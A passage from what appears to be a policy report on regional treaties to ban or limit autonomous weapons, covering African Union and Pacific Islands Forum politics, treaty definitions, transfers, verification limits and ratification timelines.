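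Two abstentions should not stop the African Union. Its Assembly of heads of state tries for consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority, as can the Peace and Security Council on matters of substance, so a reluctant member has less power to block decisions there than in CELAC or the CCW. Neither abstaining government appears to have explained its vote in detail. Burundi had earlier voted the same way as Russia, and a government that depends on a major power for arms or diplomatic support may not want to offend it over a recommendation.

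African support may also be weaker than the large majority suggests. Only three African states, Egypt, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, sponsored the October resolution. Egypt and Nigeria both own armed drones, and supporting a treaty does not require them to give up remotely piloted ones. A regional treaty would limit a government's future weapons purchases, which a UN vote does not.

Some governments already talk more about keeping up with the technology than about limiting it. At a security conference in Kigali, Rwanda's foreign minister, Olivier Nduhungirehe, said that Africa "cannot afford to fall behind" on autonomous systems and AI, according to KT Press, a Rwandan news outlet. In February 2026 the AU named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, its champion for AI. His government carried out the 2022 strike in Tigray, and he opened the country's drone factory. The AU has thus given its leading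 role on AI to a government with a strong military interest in the technology, though this doesn't show that Ethiopia would oppose human control.

A treaty would be easiest to agree while few African armies own weapons that select their own targets, and that may soon change. According to press reports, Morocco has bought the Harop, an Israeli successor to the Harpy that can home in on radar signals or let an operator choose the target. If several armies acquire such weapons before a treaty is agreed, drafters will have to either exempt existing stocks or write a text that those armies will not accept.

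### Nine years to bring the Malabo Convention into force

African treaties can take many years to enter into force after states agree on them. In June 2014, at a summit in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, AU leaders adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection that required members to pass laws on electronic commerce, data protection and cybercrime. It needed only 15 ratifications but did not take effect until June 2023, nine years later. The Treaty of Pelindaba, which needed 28, took thirteen years.

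Because the convention needed only 15 ratifications, it entered into force without Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, which are among the continent's largest economies. In June 2024 and again in March 2025, the Peace and Security Council appealed to members to join. Several governments had meanwhile passed their own data protection laws, which made the convention less urgent for them.

Delay does more damage to rules on fast-changing technology than to a ban on nuclear weapons. Nuclear bombs were still the same kind of weapon in 2009 as when Pelindaba's drafters defined them in 1995, but drones changed greatly in the nine years between the Malabo Convention's adoption and its entry into force. An African treaty on autonomous weapons signed in 2028 and ratified at Malabo's pace would take effect in 2037. A waiver clause like the one in Latin America's nuclear treaty could let it take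 effect sooner for the first governments to ratify.

African states can ratify treaties quickly. The agreement that created the African Continental Free Trade Area opened for signature in March 2018 and took effect in May 2019, after 22 ratifications. Heads of state had promoted it themselves and expected their economies to gain. They have not yet given autonomous weapons that kind of attention, and defence ministries would see a ban as a loss.

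The Peace and Security Council could act sooner, though more narrowly. It authorizes the African Union's peace operations, so it could require their troops to keep meaningful human control over every weapon they use, and this would not need ratification. In 2024 the council asked the AU Commission for rules on AI in military operations, which could have included this requirement, but two years later the ministers did not mention the request.

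## Pacific states and autonomous weapons

Governments in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa have all agreed on texts about autonomous weapons, but Pacific governments have not. No published communiqué or declaration of the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political body, is known to mention autonomous weapons. Agreement would be hard to reach, because New Zealand is among the strongest supporters of a treaty and Australia opposes one.

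### What Pacific governments have said

The Pacific Islands Forum's closest text to a position on autonomous weapons is the Blue Pacific Ocean of Peace Declaration, which leaders endorsed in Honiara, Solomon Islands, in September 2025. Fiji's prime minister, Sitiveni Rabuka, had proposed it two years earlier. The *Forum Communiqué* (2025) contains the full text. Leaders committed to preserving the region from "acts that undermine peace", but the only arms they named were nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, a term that does not normally cover autonomous weapons. They also called on all states to "promote the responsible use of technology and innovation", a phrase that could apply to almost any technology. Another clause upholds every state's right to conduct its domestic affairs, which a government could cite to defend its arms purchases.

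Newcastle University's *Ocean of Peace* links the declaration's broad wording to the difficulty of reaching consensus among such different members. Like CELAC's zone of peace, the declaration is only a political promise.

In September 2026 Forum leaders endorsed their first principles on AI, which are to guide a regional governance framework in 2027. According to Ligaiula (2026), a reporter for the news agency PINA, the leaders want AI governance to promote "meaningful human oversight" and support the use of technology for peaceful purposes. Most of his report covers skills, Pacific languages, energy use and online harm. Still, human oversight is close to the standard that treaty supporters want for weapons, so the framework would be a natural place to mention autonomous weapons.

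Individual island states have been more specific. In December 2023 the Philippines hosted 24 Indo-Pacific states and five observers near Manila for a meeting on autonomous weapons. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Calls for Indo-Pacific Voices to Address Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Risks* (2023) describes two days of discussion and a planned report, but no joint declaration. RNZ's *Palau makes stand against autonomous weapons revolution* (2023) quotes a speech by Palau's vice president, Uduch Sengebau Senior, in which she called the weapons a "clear and present danger" to marine life and the economies that depend on it. In the same speech she acknowledged that the United States is crucial to Palau's defence.

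Kiribati co-sponsored the 2024 UN resolution on autonomous weapons. *Mobilising Pacific Voices on Autonomous Weapons at the UN General Assembly* (Elisuessen, 2025) reports that 11 Pacific island states voted for it in committee and Nauru did not vote. It lists Fiji, Kiribati, Micronesia, Papua New Guinea and Samoa as formal supporters of a binding instrument. Nauru joined Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), whose supporters were ready to negotiate. At least six of the 12 Pacific island states in the UN therefore want a treaty.

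The other Pacific states seem to lack time more than conviction. Nauru is the only Pacific island state that belongs to the CCW. Elisuessen explains that Pacific missions in Geneva work mostly on trade, and that delegates in New York cover several committees at once. Bhila describes the same problem for small states across the Global South in *Strained missions*. Elisuessen also reports that no Pacific representative has disputed the need for new law. She writes for SafeGround, an Australian group that campaigns for a treaty, so the group may have found its private conversations more encouraging than they were.

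Pacific island governments are still joining weapons treaties. ICRC's *Outcomes of the 5th Pacific Islands Roundtable on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the landmine ban in 2025 and Vanuatu joined the ban on cluster munitions. The roundtable's published outcomes do not mention autonomous weapons.

### The Forum's members

The Pacific Islands Forum has 18 members: 14 island states, Australia, New Zealand, and the French territories of New Caledonia and French Polynesia. Australia has more people than all the others together. Among the island states, only Fiji, Papua New Guinea and Tonga have armed forces. France controls defence in its two territories, so neither could join a weapons treaty on its own.

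Pacific Islands Forum members can take a common position on a weapon when Australia agrees. In October 2025, Solomon Islands delivered the *Pacific Statement on Mine Action* (Australian Mission to the United Nations, 2025) on behalf of 13 Forum states, including Australia and New Zealand. But all 13 had already given up landmines. On autonomous weapons, the Forum's two largest members disagree about whether new law is needed.

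New Zealand adopted a policy in November 2021 of seeking an international ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest. Local campaigners were still asking in 2023 when it would act on the policy, Scoop reported. By November 2026 it was one of the seven states that had proposed negotiating a protocol in a single year. Its forces are buying more uncrewed aircraft and vessels, and it has no national law on autonomous weapons.

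Australia takes part in the CCW talks in Geneva but wants to keep the issue there. In May 2025 it spoke for 21 countries at the UN and called the experts' progress "promising", according to the Australian Mission to the United Nations (2025). SafeGround (2025) says that Australia treats the CCW as the only possible forum and tried to narrow the 2024 UN resolution. *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban* (Powell) lists Australia with Russia and the United States as an opponent of a binding instrument.

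Australia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough if an army controls its weapons properly. In a 2019 paper for the CCW's experts, it described a "system of control" made up of design standards, legal reviews, training, rules of engagement and command decisions. On this view, people can control a weapon without approving each target. Treaty supporters reply that commanders learn little from such a system about what the software will do in a particular place on a particular day. The two sides disagree about when people must exercise control, an issue that would come up in any regional text.

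The debate over autonomous weapons already matters for two Australian programmes. The MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing in Australia, is an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed aircraft. In December 2025 one shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile after a crew in another aircraft authorized the attack. The Ghost Shark, from the American company Anduril, is an uncrewed submarine the size of a bus, intended for surveillance and strikes. Australia committed A$1.7 billion to a fleet of them in September 2025.

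Neither the Ghost Shark submarine nor the jet is an autonomous weapon as long as a person approves the target, but that approval is harder to guarantee underwater. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, and sound signals are slow and can reveal a submarine's position. A Ghost Shark on a long patrol might have to surface for approval, abandon the attack or attack without approval. A rule requiring that a person be able to intervene would therefore restrict the submarine much more than the jet.

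### What outside forces may do in the region

Most of the other advanced weapons in the Pacific belong to outside powers, which keep forces there under agreements or because they govern territory in the region.

| Place | Outside power | Its rights |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Palau | United States | Runs their defence and can keep other countries' forces out |
| Guam, Northern Marianas | United States | Governs them and needs no other state's consent for its bases |
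| Australia | United States | Uses agreed bases and rotates marines, bombers and, from 2027, submarines |
| Papua New Guinea | United States | Uses agreed ports and airfields under a 2023 agreement |
| New Caledonia, French Polynesia | France | Controls defence and keeps forces in both |
| Solomon Islands | China | May send police and troops at the government's request, according to a leaked draft of their 2022 pact |

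The United States has its strongest rights in the three countries with compacts of free association. Under these agreements the islands govern themselves and receive American funding, while the United States takes full responsibility for their defence. It can set up bases under further agreements, and already has a missile test range at Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The island governments must not do anything that the United States, after consulting them, considers incompatible with its defence role. That could easily include passing a law against American autonomous weapons. The United States renewed its funding for 20 years in 2024, so the islands may not have much bargaining power again until the 2040s.

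The compacts contain some limits on weapons. The United States has agreed not to test nuclear weapons in any of the three countries, although the Marshall Islands and Micronesia could consent to lift that ban. An island government could ask for a similar clause on autonomous weapons, which would be more likely to succeed than passing a law and waiting for Washington to object.

Guam, which hosts American bombers and submarines, is the hardest case. It and American Samoa became associate members of the Forum in 2024, and Devpolicy's *Affirmed, noted, endorsed* (2026) reports that both now want full membership. Neither could sign a weapons treaty, and admitting them would give the Forum two more full members whose defence an outside power controls.

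### Why stationing and testing matter more than possession

Most of the 14 island states have no army, so almost nothing would change if they all promised never to own autonomous weapons. A ban on stationing would affect the countries that do have these weapons, because it would require each member to keep foreign autonomous weapons off its land and out of any base it hosts.

Australia joined the global ban on cluster munitions and in 2012 made it a crime for its own people to use or stockpile them. But parliament added a defence for visiting forces from countries outside the treaty, so American troops could legally store cluster munitions on Australian bases. The government said it would not approve such stockpiles, but a later government could change that policy. A treaty on autonomous weapons that banned only possession would also let its members host weapons belonging to countries outside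 it.

Stop Killer Robots' *Pacific Island States and the Governance of Autonomous Weapons Systems* finds that island governments connect autonomous weapons with the nuclear tests that outsiders carried out in the Pacific, and urges them to develop positions on testing by other states. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, mainly with a war against China in mind. American forces will want to practise with these systems in the waters where they expect to use them, which include parts of the western Pacific.

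A ban on stationing or testing would leave most of the region open, because most of it is sea. Kiribati has about 800 square kilometres of land and an exclusive economic zone of more than 3 million square kilometres. Foreign navies may operate in such zones, and DAWN counts only 17 states that have tried to restrict what they do there. An uncrewed submarine could therefore patrol or train 13 nautical miles from an island whose government had banned it from the harbour. It would also be unclear when a visit becomes stationing, as it is under the Treaty of Rarotonga.

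### A treaty of the whole Forum

A treaty covering the whole Forum could bind 16 states, made up of the 14 island states, Australia and New Zealand. France would have to accept obligations for its two territories through a protocol. It might, since it joined Brazil's 2025 statement in favour of negotiations.

This option would change the most and is the least likely, because it would cover Australia's own programmes and American forces on Australian bases. The Forum works by consensus, so Australia could block a text before anyone signed it. Amending the Treaty of Rarotonga to cover autonomous weapons would be no easier, because every member must accept an amendment.

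Forum governments are cautious about binding security commitments in general. In 2026, Solomon Islands Prime Minister Matthew Wale proposed a regional security treaty. *Pacific foreign ministers to discuss Solomons’ idea for regional security treaty* (Fuatai, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the treaty could make consultation mandatory, a significant change for a body that works through agreed statements. Leaders sent the proposal back to members for more discussion, according to Islands Business' *Forum outcomes highlight “complex and challenging strategic environment”*.

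Australia might accept a Forum treaty that restated existing law and left each member to judge its own weapons. It would change very little, and it could be worse than no treaty if Australian diplomats cited it as proof that the region needed no global ban. A sentence in the 2027 AI framework on human control of weapons would be more useful, even without legal force. New Zealand will host the summit that year, so it can put the subject on the agenda.

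### A treaty of island states without Australia

The island states could avoid an Australian veto by negotiating among themselves, with New Zealand if it wished to join. They already have their own group at the UN, the Pacific Small Island Developing States, and a precedent in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which also bans stationing them on members' territory. Every Forum member has joined that treaty except Australia, Papua New Guinea, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and the French territories.

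A regional treaty could bind up to 14 states, or 15 with New Zealand, but existing agreements would limit what some of them could accept. The three compact states would need the United States to tolerate their participation. Palau joined the nuclear ban, so a compact does not rule out every weapons treaty. Papua New Guinea would have to reconcile a stationing ban with its 2023 agreement with the United States. Under a treaty in force since 2024, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement to any security arrangement with another country, and Nauru signed a similar treaty later that year. Australia could argue that an arms control treaty counts as such an arrangement.

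A treaty among the island states with the fewest commitments of this kind would close their ports and airfields to future deployments, whether American, Australian or Chinese. That could matter if a government later wanted to lease a wharf to a foreign navy, because it would first have to publicly withdraw from the treaty. The treaty would not remove any weapon now in the region, since these states host no permanent foreign bases.

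Island states might also disagree about China. Nauru and Kiribati declined to condemn its missile test in August 2026, according to Cagurangan's *Pacific Islands Forum rebukes China’s missile test*. They would find it easier to support a rule that applied equally to every outside power than a statement about one, and a treaty could take effect without them.

### National bans

A state could ban autonomous weapons without its neighbours' consent. The ban would bind its own forces and citizens, and any foreign forces that wanted to enter its territory. New Zealand passed such a ban on nuclear weapons in 1987. Under that law, the prime minister may admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear explosives. The prime minister relies on New Zealand's own information, so the United States never has to say what is on board.

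The same procedure could work for autonomous weapons, but officials would need a narrow definition of what is banned. A ban on weapons that target people would let in most allied ships, but one that included automatic anti-missile guns, which New Zealand's own frigates carry, would keep them out. Under the narrower ban, officials could ask visiting navies about the few systems in doubt. New Zealand is the country in the region most likely to pass such a law, but a later parliament could repeal it.

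Palau tried to go further by putting its ban in the constitution. The text that took effect in 1981 barred nuclear weapons from the country unless 75 per cent of voters approved. The United States would not accept this limit on its defence rights, so its compact with Palau needed 75 per cent approval. In seven votes between 1983 and 1990, majorities supported the compact but fell short of that threshold. Palauans then amended the constitution so that a simple majority could approve the compact, and it took effect in 1994. In it, the United States promised not to test or store nuclear weapons in Palau but kept the right to send in ships and aircraft without saying whether they carried any.

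## What a binding regional treaty on autonomous weapons would have to contain

Zając (2022), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, opposes a global ban on autonomous weapons, but two months before the Belén conference he made a case for regional bans in *Beyond Deadlock*. He treats them as a fallback in case engineers cannot make the weapons comply with the laws of war. If engineers can, he thinks regional bans would do harm, as a ban on precision-guided bombs would today.

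He starts from a list of 40 governments that had endorsed a ban. Few are military powers, but he counts 13 in Latin America (the list names 15) and 11 in Africa, against four in Europe. The Belén Communiqué soon confirmed that support in Latin America was real, but endorsing a ban did not commit a government to anything. Argentina and Nicaragua are on the list, yet both abstained on the UN resolution of December 2025. In Africa, the 11 governments are a small minority.

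The next step in Zając's argument, and probably the weakest, is that outside powers would gain from a regional ban. He reasons that even countries that build autonomous weapons want to keep them from unstable governments and armed groups, just as the nuclear powers wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. He credits outside pressure and intelligence with much of the success of the Treaty of Pelindaba. But Turkey and China sell armed drones in Africa, whereas the nuclear powers were not selling bombs there. Zając doubts that export income alone would turn suppliers against a ban, because they would serve their own forces and closest allies first. Turkey's sales to at least six African governments are evidence against this.

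He also argues that a ban would be worthwhile even if it collapsed after twenty years, because the region would have skipped the earliest and least reliable weapons. This argument is stronger because it relies little on help from outsiders, but it assumes that armed groups inside the region do not get the weapons first.

Zając concedes that enforcement would be much harder than for nuclear weapons, because many more actors could acquire autonomous weapons and hide them. Those outside the treaty might also exploit their advantage over states that had given the weapons up. He wants a coalition to deter them, and a stigma like the one on using nuclear weapons against a country that has none. No such stigma exists yet for autonomous weapons. He does not explain how a region would detect violations, which is the hardest part of drafting a treaty.

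### Definition

Drafters could borrow a definition from the CCW talks in Geneva. For *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by a Swedish peace research institute, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) interviewed diplomats from every UN regional group. They advise states to build on the CCW experts' running draft in whatever forum they choose, because governments already treat it as the record of their views.

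The definition in the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, the CCW's expert group, covers any system that "can" find and attack a target without an operator's intervention. Because "can" refers to ability, a drone with an autonomous mode would count even if its owner kept that mode switched off. A system still meets the definition if an operator sets the target's parameters in advance, so the Harpy is covered.

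The Treaty of Tlatelolco's distinction between a warhead and the missile that carries it would be hard to apply to a drone and its targeting software, because an inspector can't see that software is gone as they can with a warhead, and a technician can reload it in minutes.

The treaty must then divide the weapons it has defined into those it bans and those it limits. Article 36's *Regulating autonomy in weapons systems* and the CARICOM Declaration both set out two bans, with limits on everything else. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) offers wording for the ban on targeting people. The ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase comes almost unchanged from the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, so most governments already know how to apply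 it.

The ICRC also wants the remaining weapons limited to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The experts' earlier drafts included the restriction to military objectives by nature, but the 2026 draft left it out. A regional treaty could restore it and keep the 2026 draft's ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

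### Territory and conduct

Nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties combine rules about places, such as bans on stationing nuclear weapons in the zone, with rules about conduct, such as the Treaty of Pelindaba's ban on making them anywhere. A treaty on autonomous weapons needs both, but the rules about conduct would matter more, because an autonomous aircraft can take off outside the region and arrive within the hour, and a party's troops may serve in peace operations abroad.

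The territorial rule should probably stop at the 12-mile limit, to avoid the dispute over economic zones that has held back the Treaty of Bangkok.

Caribbean governments want rules for the police as well as for armies. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a global treaty, describes two ways to achieve this in *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020). One is to ban whole classes of weapon, because such bans apply "under any circumstances", including peacetime. The other is a general duty to keep meaningful human control over "the use of force", a term that appears in both human rights law and the laws of war.

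### Possession and existing stocks

The treaties on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions ban using, developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, keeping and transferring the weapons, and helping others to do any of this. A regional treaty could copy that list. Banning development would be the difficult part, because software that recognizes vehicles for a weapon can also be used to count traffic.

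Human Rights Watch cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans toxic chemicals only when someone intends them as weapons. An equivalent rule for software would apply once an engineer connects target recognition to a weapon's release. This rule would be clearer than the Treaty of Pelindaba's ban on nuclear weapons research, which depends on the researcher's purpose.

Governments that already own autonomous weapons would need a deadline for destroying or disabling them. The Mine Ban Treaty gives members four years to destroy their stocks, and the cluster munitions convention gives them eight. Removing a drone's autonomous function would be cheaper than destroying the drone, but easy to undo. The December 2025 draft lets states keep a minimal number of unlawful weapons for training and developing countermeasures until they no longer need them. Armies facing gangs with autonomous drones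 would insist on a similar exception.

A regional treaty should also include two of Zając's other proposals. He wants states to treat private ownership of armed drones as seriously as they treat illegal explosives, which would extend the approach of the inter-American firearms convention. He also wants a moratorium on weapons that change their own software based on combat experience, since nobody would have reviewed the new behaviour.

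### Transfer

The ECOWAS small arms convention is the best model for imports. States applying for an exemption under it already list the weapons' serial numbers, and an application for a drone could also give the software version and describe every targeting function.

A rifle keeps the same serial number for life, but a drone's software may change several times a year without any physical shipment. The treaty should therefore define a transfer to include software, updates and remote services, such as a contractor abroad switching on a function. An exemption would then cover one version of a weapon, and adding a targeting function would require a new exemption. Routine repairs would not, because reviewing them all would overwhelm the commission.

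### Foreign bases and transit

A new treaty could set a limit, perhaps 30 days, after which a visit counts as stationing, and so avoid the arguments over long visits under the Rarotonga and Pelindaba treaties. The United States would object, and some members with American bases would refuse to sign.

The treaty should also forbid members to let anyone launch or control an autonomous attack from their territory, a rule that the nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties lack. Without it, a foreign force could arrive, attack and leave during a permitted visit. The rule would extend the ban on assistance in the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, and it would have to apply without an exception for allied forces like the one in Australia's cluster munitions law.

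A regional treaty should not restrict transit. Foreign ships have a right of passage through territorial waters, and trying to limit it would repeat ASEAN's quarrel with the nuclear powers. For ports and airfields, New Zealand's nuclear law is a good model because visiting ships and aircraft never have to declare what they carry.

### Why inspection is the weakest point

The nuclear zones rely on measurement. A country cannot build a bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and IAEA inspectors can weigh and sample both. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

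Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, find that researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that other experts would all accept. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly points out that a forbidden computation in a data centre leaves no physical trace.

Watching a drone fly gives inspectors only limited evidence of whether it can attack without human approval. In a typical loitering munition that requires approval, a camera detects shapes, and software sorts them into types and shows the operator a likely target. The munition dives after the operator presses a button. Because software already does everything else, a programmer can remove the operator's role by deleting only the instruction to wait for approval.

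An inspector might see a munition wait for approval, but a file loaded later could remove that step without changing the aircraft's appearance or weight. Reading the source code would not be enough unless inspectors could also show that the same code ran on every munition and that no other version existed.

Other treaties have operated without working inspections, with mixed results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member demand a challenge inspection of another, but that no member had ever done so. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and states have violated it.

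*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military factories as highly feasible within two to four years, although secrecy and a lack of political will would be large obstacles. Its concern is especially powerful new weapons. Factory inspections would do little to control autonomy, because an army can add it to a weapon after delivery.

A better test would be for an inspector to pick a munition at random from a depot, launch it over a range, jam its connection to the operator and see whether it attacked a dummy target. An attack would clearly show that the munition was autonomous. If it circled or landed instead, that result would apply only to the software loaded that day, and a hidden setting could defeat the test.

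### Substitutes for inspection

Inspectors cannot prove that a weapon lacks autonomy, so the treaty would have to make violations harder to hide. It could start by requiring the supplier disclosure that Hassen, of the Institute for Security Studies, proposes for African buyers. Sellers can ignore one small customer more easily than a whole region that refuses to buy without disclosure.

Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and check again after any change that significantly affects how it identifies, selects or engages targets. These legal reviews are not mandatory, and states share them only if they want to. A regional treaty could make both reviews compulsory and require a summary for the commission. An army would still judge its own weapons, but later evidence could contradict the summary its officials had signed.

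Strike records are probably the most useful substitute. The ICRC defends a provision in the 2026 draft that requires weapons to be traceable, and a treaty could define traceability. For each attack, the control station would store the target image, the software version, the time and the name of the person who approved the attack. After a complaint, the government would have to hand over the record, and a missing record would count against it. A government could forge a record, but the forgery would have to match witness accounts, wreckage and other records.

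Fujimoto and Benz suggest that formal arms control for AI may be premature and that states could begin with confidence-building measures, which rely on openness instead of agreed limits. The substitutes above are close to such measures. They would expose careless violations and embarrass dishonest governments, but a determined government could probably cheat for years.

### Withdrawal

Under the Treaty of Rarotonga, a member may leave only if another member commits a serious violation, and it must give twelve months' notice. The ECOWAS convention has the same notice period. A year's warning is useful when a weapon takes years to build, but much less useful if a government can switch on autonomy across its drone fleet the day the notice expires.

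Governments do leave such treaties when they feel threatened. Five European states that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, after six months' notice. That treaty has one safeguard worth copying, which is that a state at war when its notice runs out remains bound until the war ends.

Zając prefers renewable moratoria of several years to permanent bans, because nobody knows how good the software will become. An expiry date would suit cautious governments, but their armies might wait for the moratorium to end. A permanent treaty with a technical annex that members could revise every five years by a two-thirds vote would keep the flexibility without an expiry date.

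### Protocols for outside states

Members could use a protocol to ask the major powers not to use autonomous weapons against them, modeled on the nuclear assurances. The protocol should protect named states rather than a whole zone, because the nuclear powers refused zone-wide wording in Southeast Asia. Members would also have to decide whether to accept signatures with interpretive declarations, as in Latin America, or hold out for unconditional ones, as ASEAN has.

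A second protocol, for exporters, would be new. The nuclear-weapon-free zones did not need one because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons. No global treaty forbids the sale of autonomous weapons. Exporting states could promise to license drones and targeting updates for the region only if the commission had issued a certificate, as Britain does for small arms going to ECOWAS countries. Turkey's signature would matter more in Africa than Russia's, but Turkey has little reason to sign unless members also promise to keep buying its remotely piloted drones.

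### A munition that gains autonomy in an update

Suppose a member buys 100 loitering munitions in 2030. An operator must approve each attack, so the munitions fall outside the treaty's definition of autonomous weapons. In 2032 the manufacturer sends an update that makes a munition choose and attack any vehicle matching its stored types if jamming cuts the link to the operator. The update also repairs a security flaw, so an army that refuses it leaves its munitions open to hacking.

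The munitions fall under the treaty as soon as the army installs the update, because they can now select and engage a target on their own. If the definition depended on how the munitions were used, the army could keep them for years and break no rule until a link failed in battle.

Whether the army may keep autonomous weapons that attack vehicles depends on which vehicles are on their target list. Weapons that attack only tanks would be legal under restrictions, because tanks are military by nature. Adding pickup trucks would be unlawful because they are not military by nature, though they would be the most tempting addition because many armed groups drive them.

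The update is also a transfer that needs an exemption, and the army should have reviewed it before installing it. Both duties fall on the buyer because the manufacturer's government has not signed the treaty. If the army skips them, inspectors are unlikely to notice. A neighbouring state that received the same update for the same model, or a journalist who reads the manufacturer's advertising, is much more likely to notice.

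The remedy could be harsh. If the manufacturer will not supply the security repair separately, the army has to retire 100 weapons because of a function it never requested. A one-year grace period would be fair, provided the army declares the problem at once. It would be cheaper to settle the matter in 2030 with a contract that requires the manufacturer to deliver security repairs and targeting functions separately.

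### Autonomous aircraft at a foreign base

Suppose an outside power has a base in a member state under an agreement that predates the treaty. It flies in six autonomous aircraft for an exercise. In the fifth week it launches them against an armed group in a neighbouring country, also a member.

The outside power has not joined the protocol, so its attack does not violate the treaty, although the UN Charter and the laws of war still apply. The host may have violated the treaty, depending on its terms. If the treaty copied Rarotonga, the host could call the five-week stay a visit. If the treaty set a 30-day limit, the host would have been in violation before the attack began. If it banned launches, a host that let the aircraft take off would be in violation on the first day.

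Under New Zealand's approach, the host would have to satisfy itself that the aircraft were not autonomous before it let them land. Not knowing would therefore be no defence, even though the visitors never say whether a person approves the targets.

The older base agreement creates a harder problem. Joining a treaty with its neighbours does not cancel the host's promises to the outside power, so the host may be bound by both. It would have to renegotiate the base agreement before ratifying, and the Marshall Islands, for example, might well fail to get American consent.

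The neighbour could bring a complaint only against the host. The commission could call for the aircraft to leave and, if the treaty allowed it, suspend the host's vote, but it could do nothing to the outside power. If the aircraft had taken off from a ship 20 miles offshore, the neighbour would have had nobody to complain against under the treaty.

### How soon a treaty could bind anyone

The table shows how long five regional treaties took to enter into force after opening for signature, and when a treaty opened in June 2028 would take effect at each of those paces. For Tlatelolco, the period ends on the date the eleventh state became a full member, which allowed OPANAL to begin work.

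| Treaty | Opened | In force | Ratifications needed | Time taken | If opened in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | February 1967 | April 1969 | 11, with waivers | 2 years 2 months | August 2030 |
| Rarotonga | August 1985 | December 1986 | 8 | 1 year 4 months | October 2029 |
| Bangkok | December 1995 | March 1997 | 7 | 1 year 3 months | September 2029 |
| Pelindaba | April 1996 | July 2009 | 28 | 13 years 3 months | September 2041 |
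| ECOWAS small arms | June 2006 | September 2009 | 9 | 3 years 3 months | September 2031 |

In the middle case, the treaty would enter into force in August 2030. The number of ratifications required seems to affect the timing more than the share of the region they represent. The Bangkok Treaty needed ratification by seven of its ten signatories and took fifteen months to enter into force. The Pelindaba Treaty needed only a bare majority of Africa's states, but that was a much larger group, and it took longer. Five treaties are too few to prove this pattern, and Africa's civil wars also slowed Pelindaba.

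A lower ratification threshold would bring the treaty into force sooner. The inter-American firearms convention needed only two ratifications and took effect in July 1998, less than eight months after it opened for signature. A treaty on autonomous weapons with the same rule, or with Tlatelolco's waiver, could bind its first members before the end of 2028. They would probably be states like Costa Rica, which has no army and little to give up. Opening the treaty in 2028 is an optimistic assumption, because Tlatelolco's drafters needed nearly two years and nobody has yet convened a commission to draft a regional treaty.

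### A treaty of willing states outside the CCW

The main alternative is a global treaty among the states that want one. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) proposed this after eight years of talks in Geneva, using the landmine and cluster munitions treaties as models. Canada began the landmine process in October 1996 with 75 states, and 121 signed the finished treaty 14 months later. Norway began the cluster munitions process in February 2007 with 46 states, and 107 adopted a text 15 months later.

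In both cases, governments had to endorse the goal of a ban before they could take full part in the final negotiations, which kept out states that only wanted to obstruct. The rules also allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. Nobody ever called one, but the possibility discouraged governments from holding out.

There is enough support to begin. Seventy-six states were ready to negotiate by September 2026, slightly more than the 75 that gathered in Ottawa. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from Stop Killer Robots, gives the count for that more general position at the midpoint of the November conference.

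A regional treaty would not necessarily take effect faster than a global one, either. The Mine Ban Treaty needed 40 ratifications and took effect 15 months after it opened for signature, as quickly as the Bangkok Treaty, which needed only seven. The Arms Trade Treaty needed 50 and took a year and a half. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also needed 50 and took over three years, about a quarter of the time the Pelindaba Treaty took.

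The objections are political. Most of the diplomats Blanchard and Goussac interviewed thought a process outside the UN would have less legitimacy and was undesirable until states had exhausted the UN's options. Some regretted how quickly supporters of the nuclear ban had moved. With the CCW talks extended to 2028, governments that want to try the UN first have a reason to keep waiting.

Human Rights Watch replies that a treaty's legitimacy comes from its membership. In 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 parties and the CCW had 126. Human Rights Watch adds that more than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions joined the talks on banning them. It is doubtful that Turkey, Israel or South Korea would attend similar talks on autonomous weapons, though a regional treaty would not include them either.

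A treaty of willing states would clearly be better for definitions and bans, because one text could cover Austria, Mexico, Sierra Leone and New Zealand, and exporters would face one set of rules. A regional treaty is better suited to matters that neighbours share, such as how long a foreign aircraft may stay, who approves an import and which court hears a complaint. African governments could adopt rules on these matters as a supplement to the wider treaty. They could also adopt the supplement first, as long as it used the Geneva definition so that the two texts would be compatible.

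## Whether regional rules restrain the major powers

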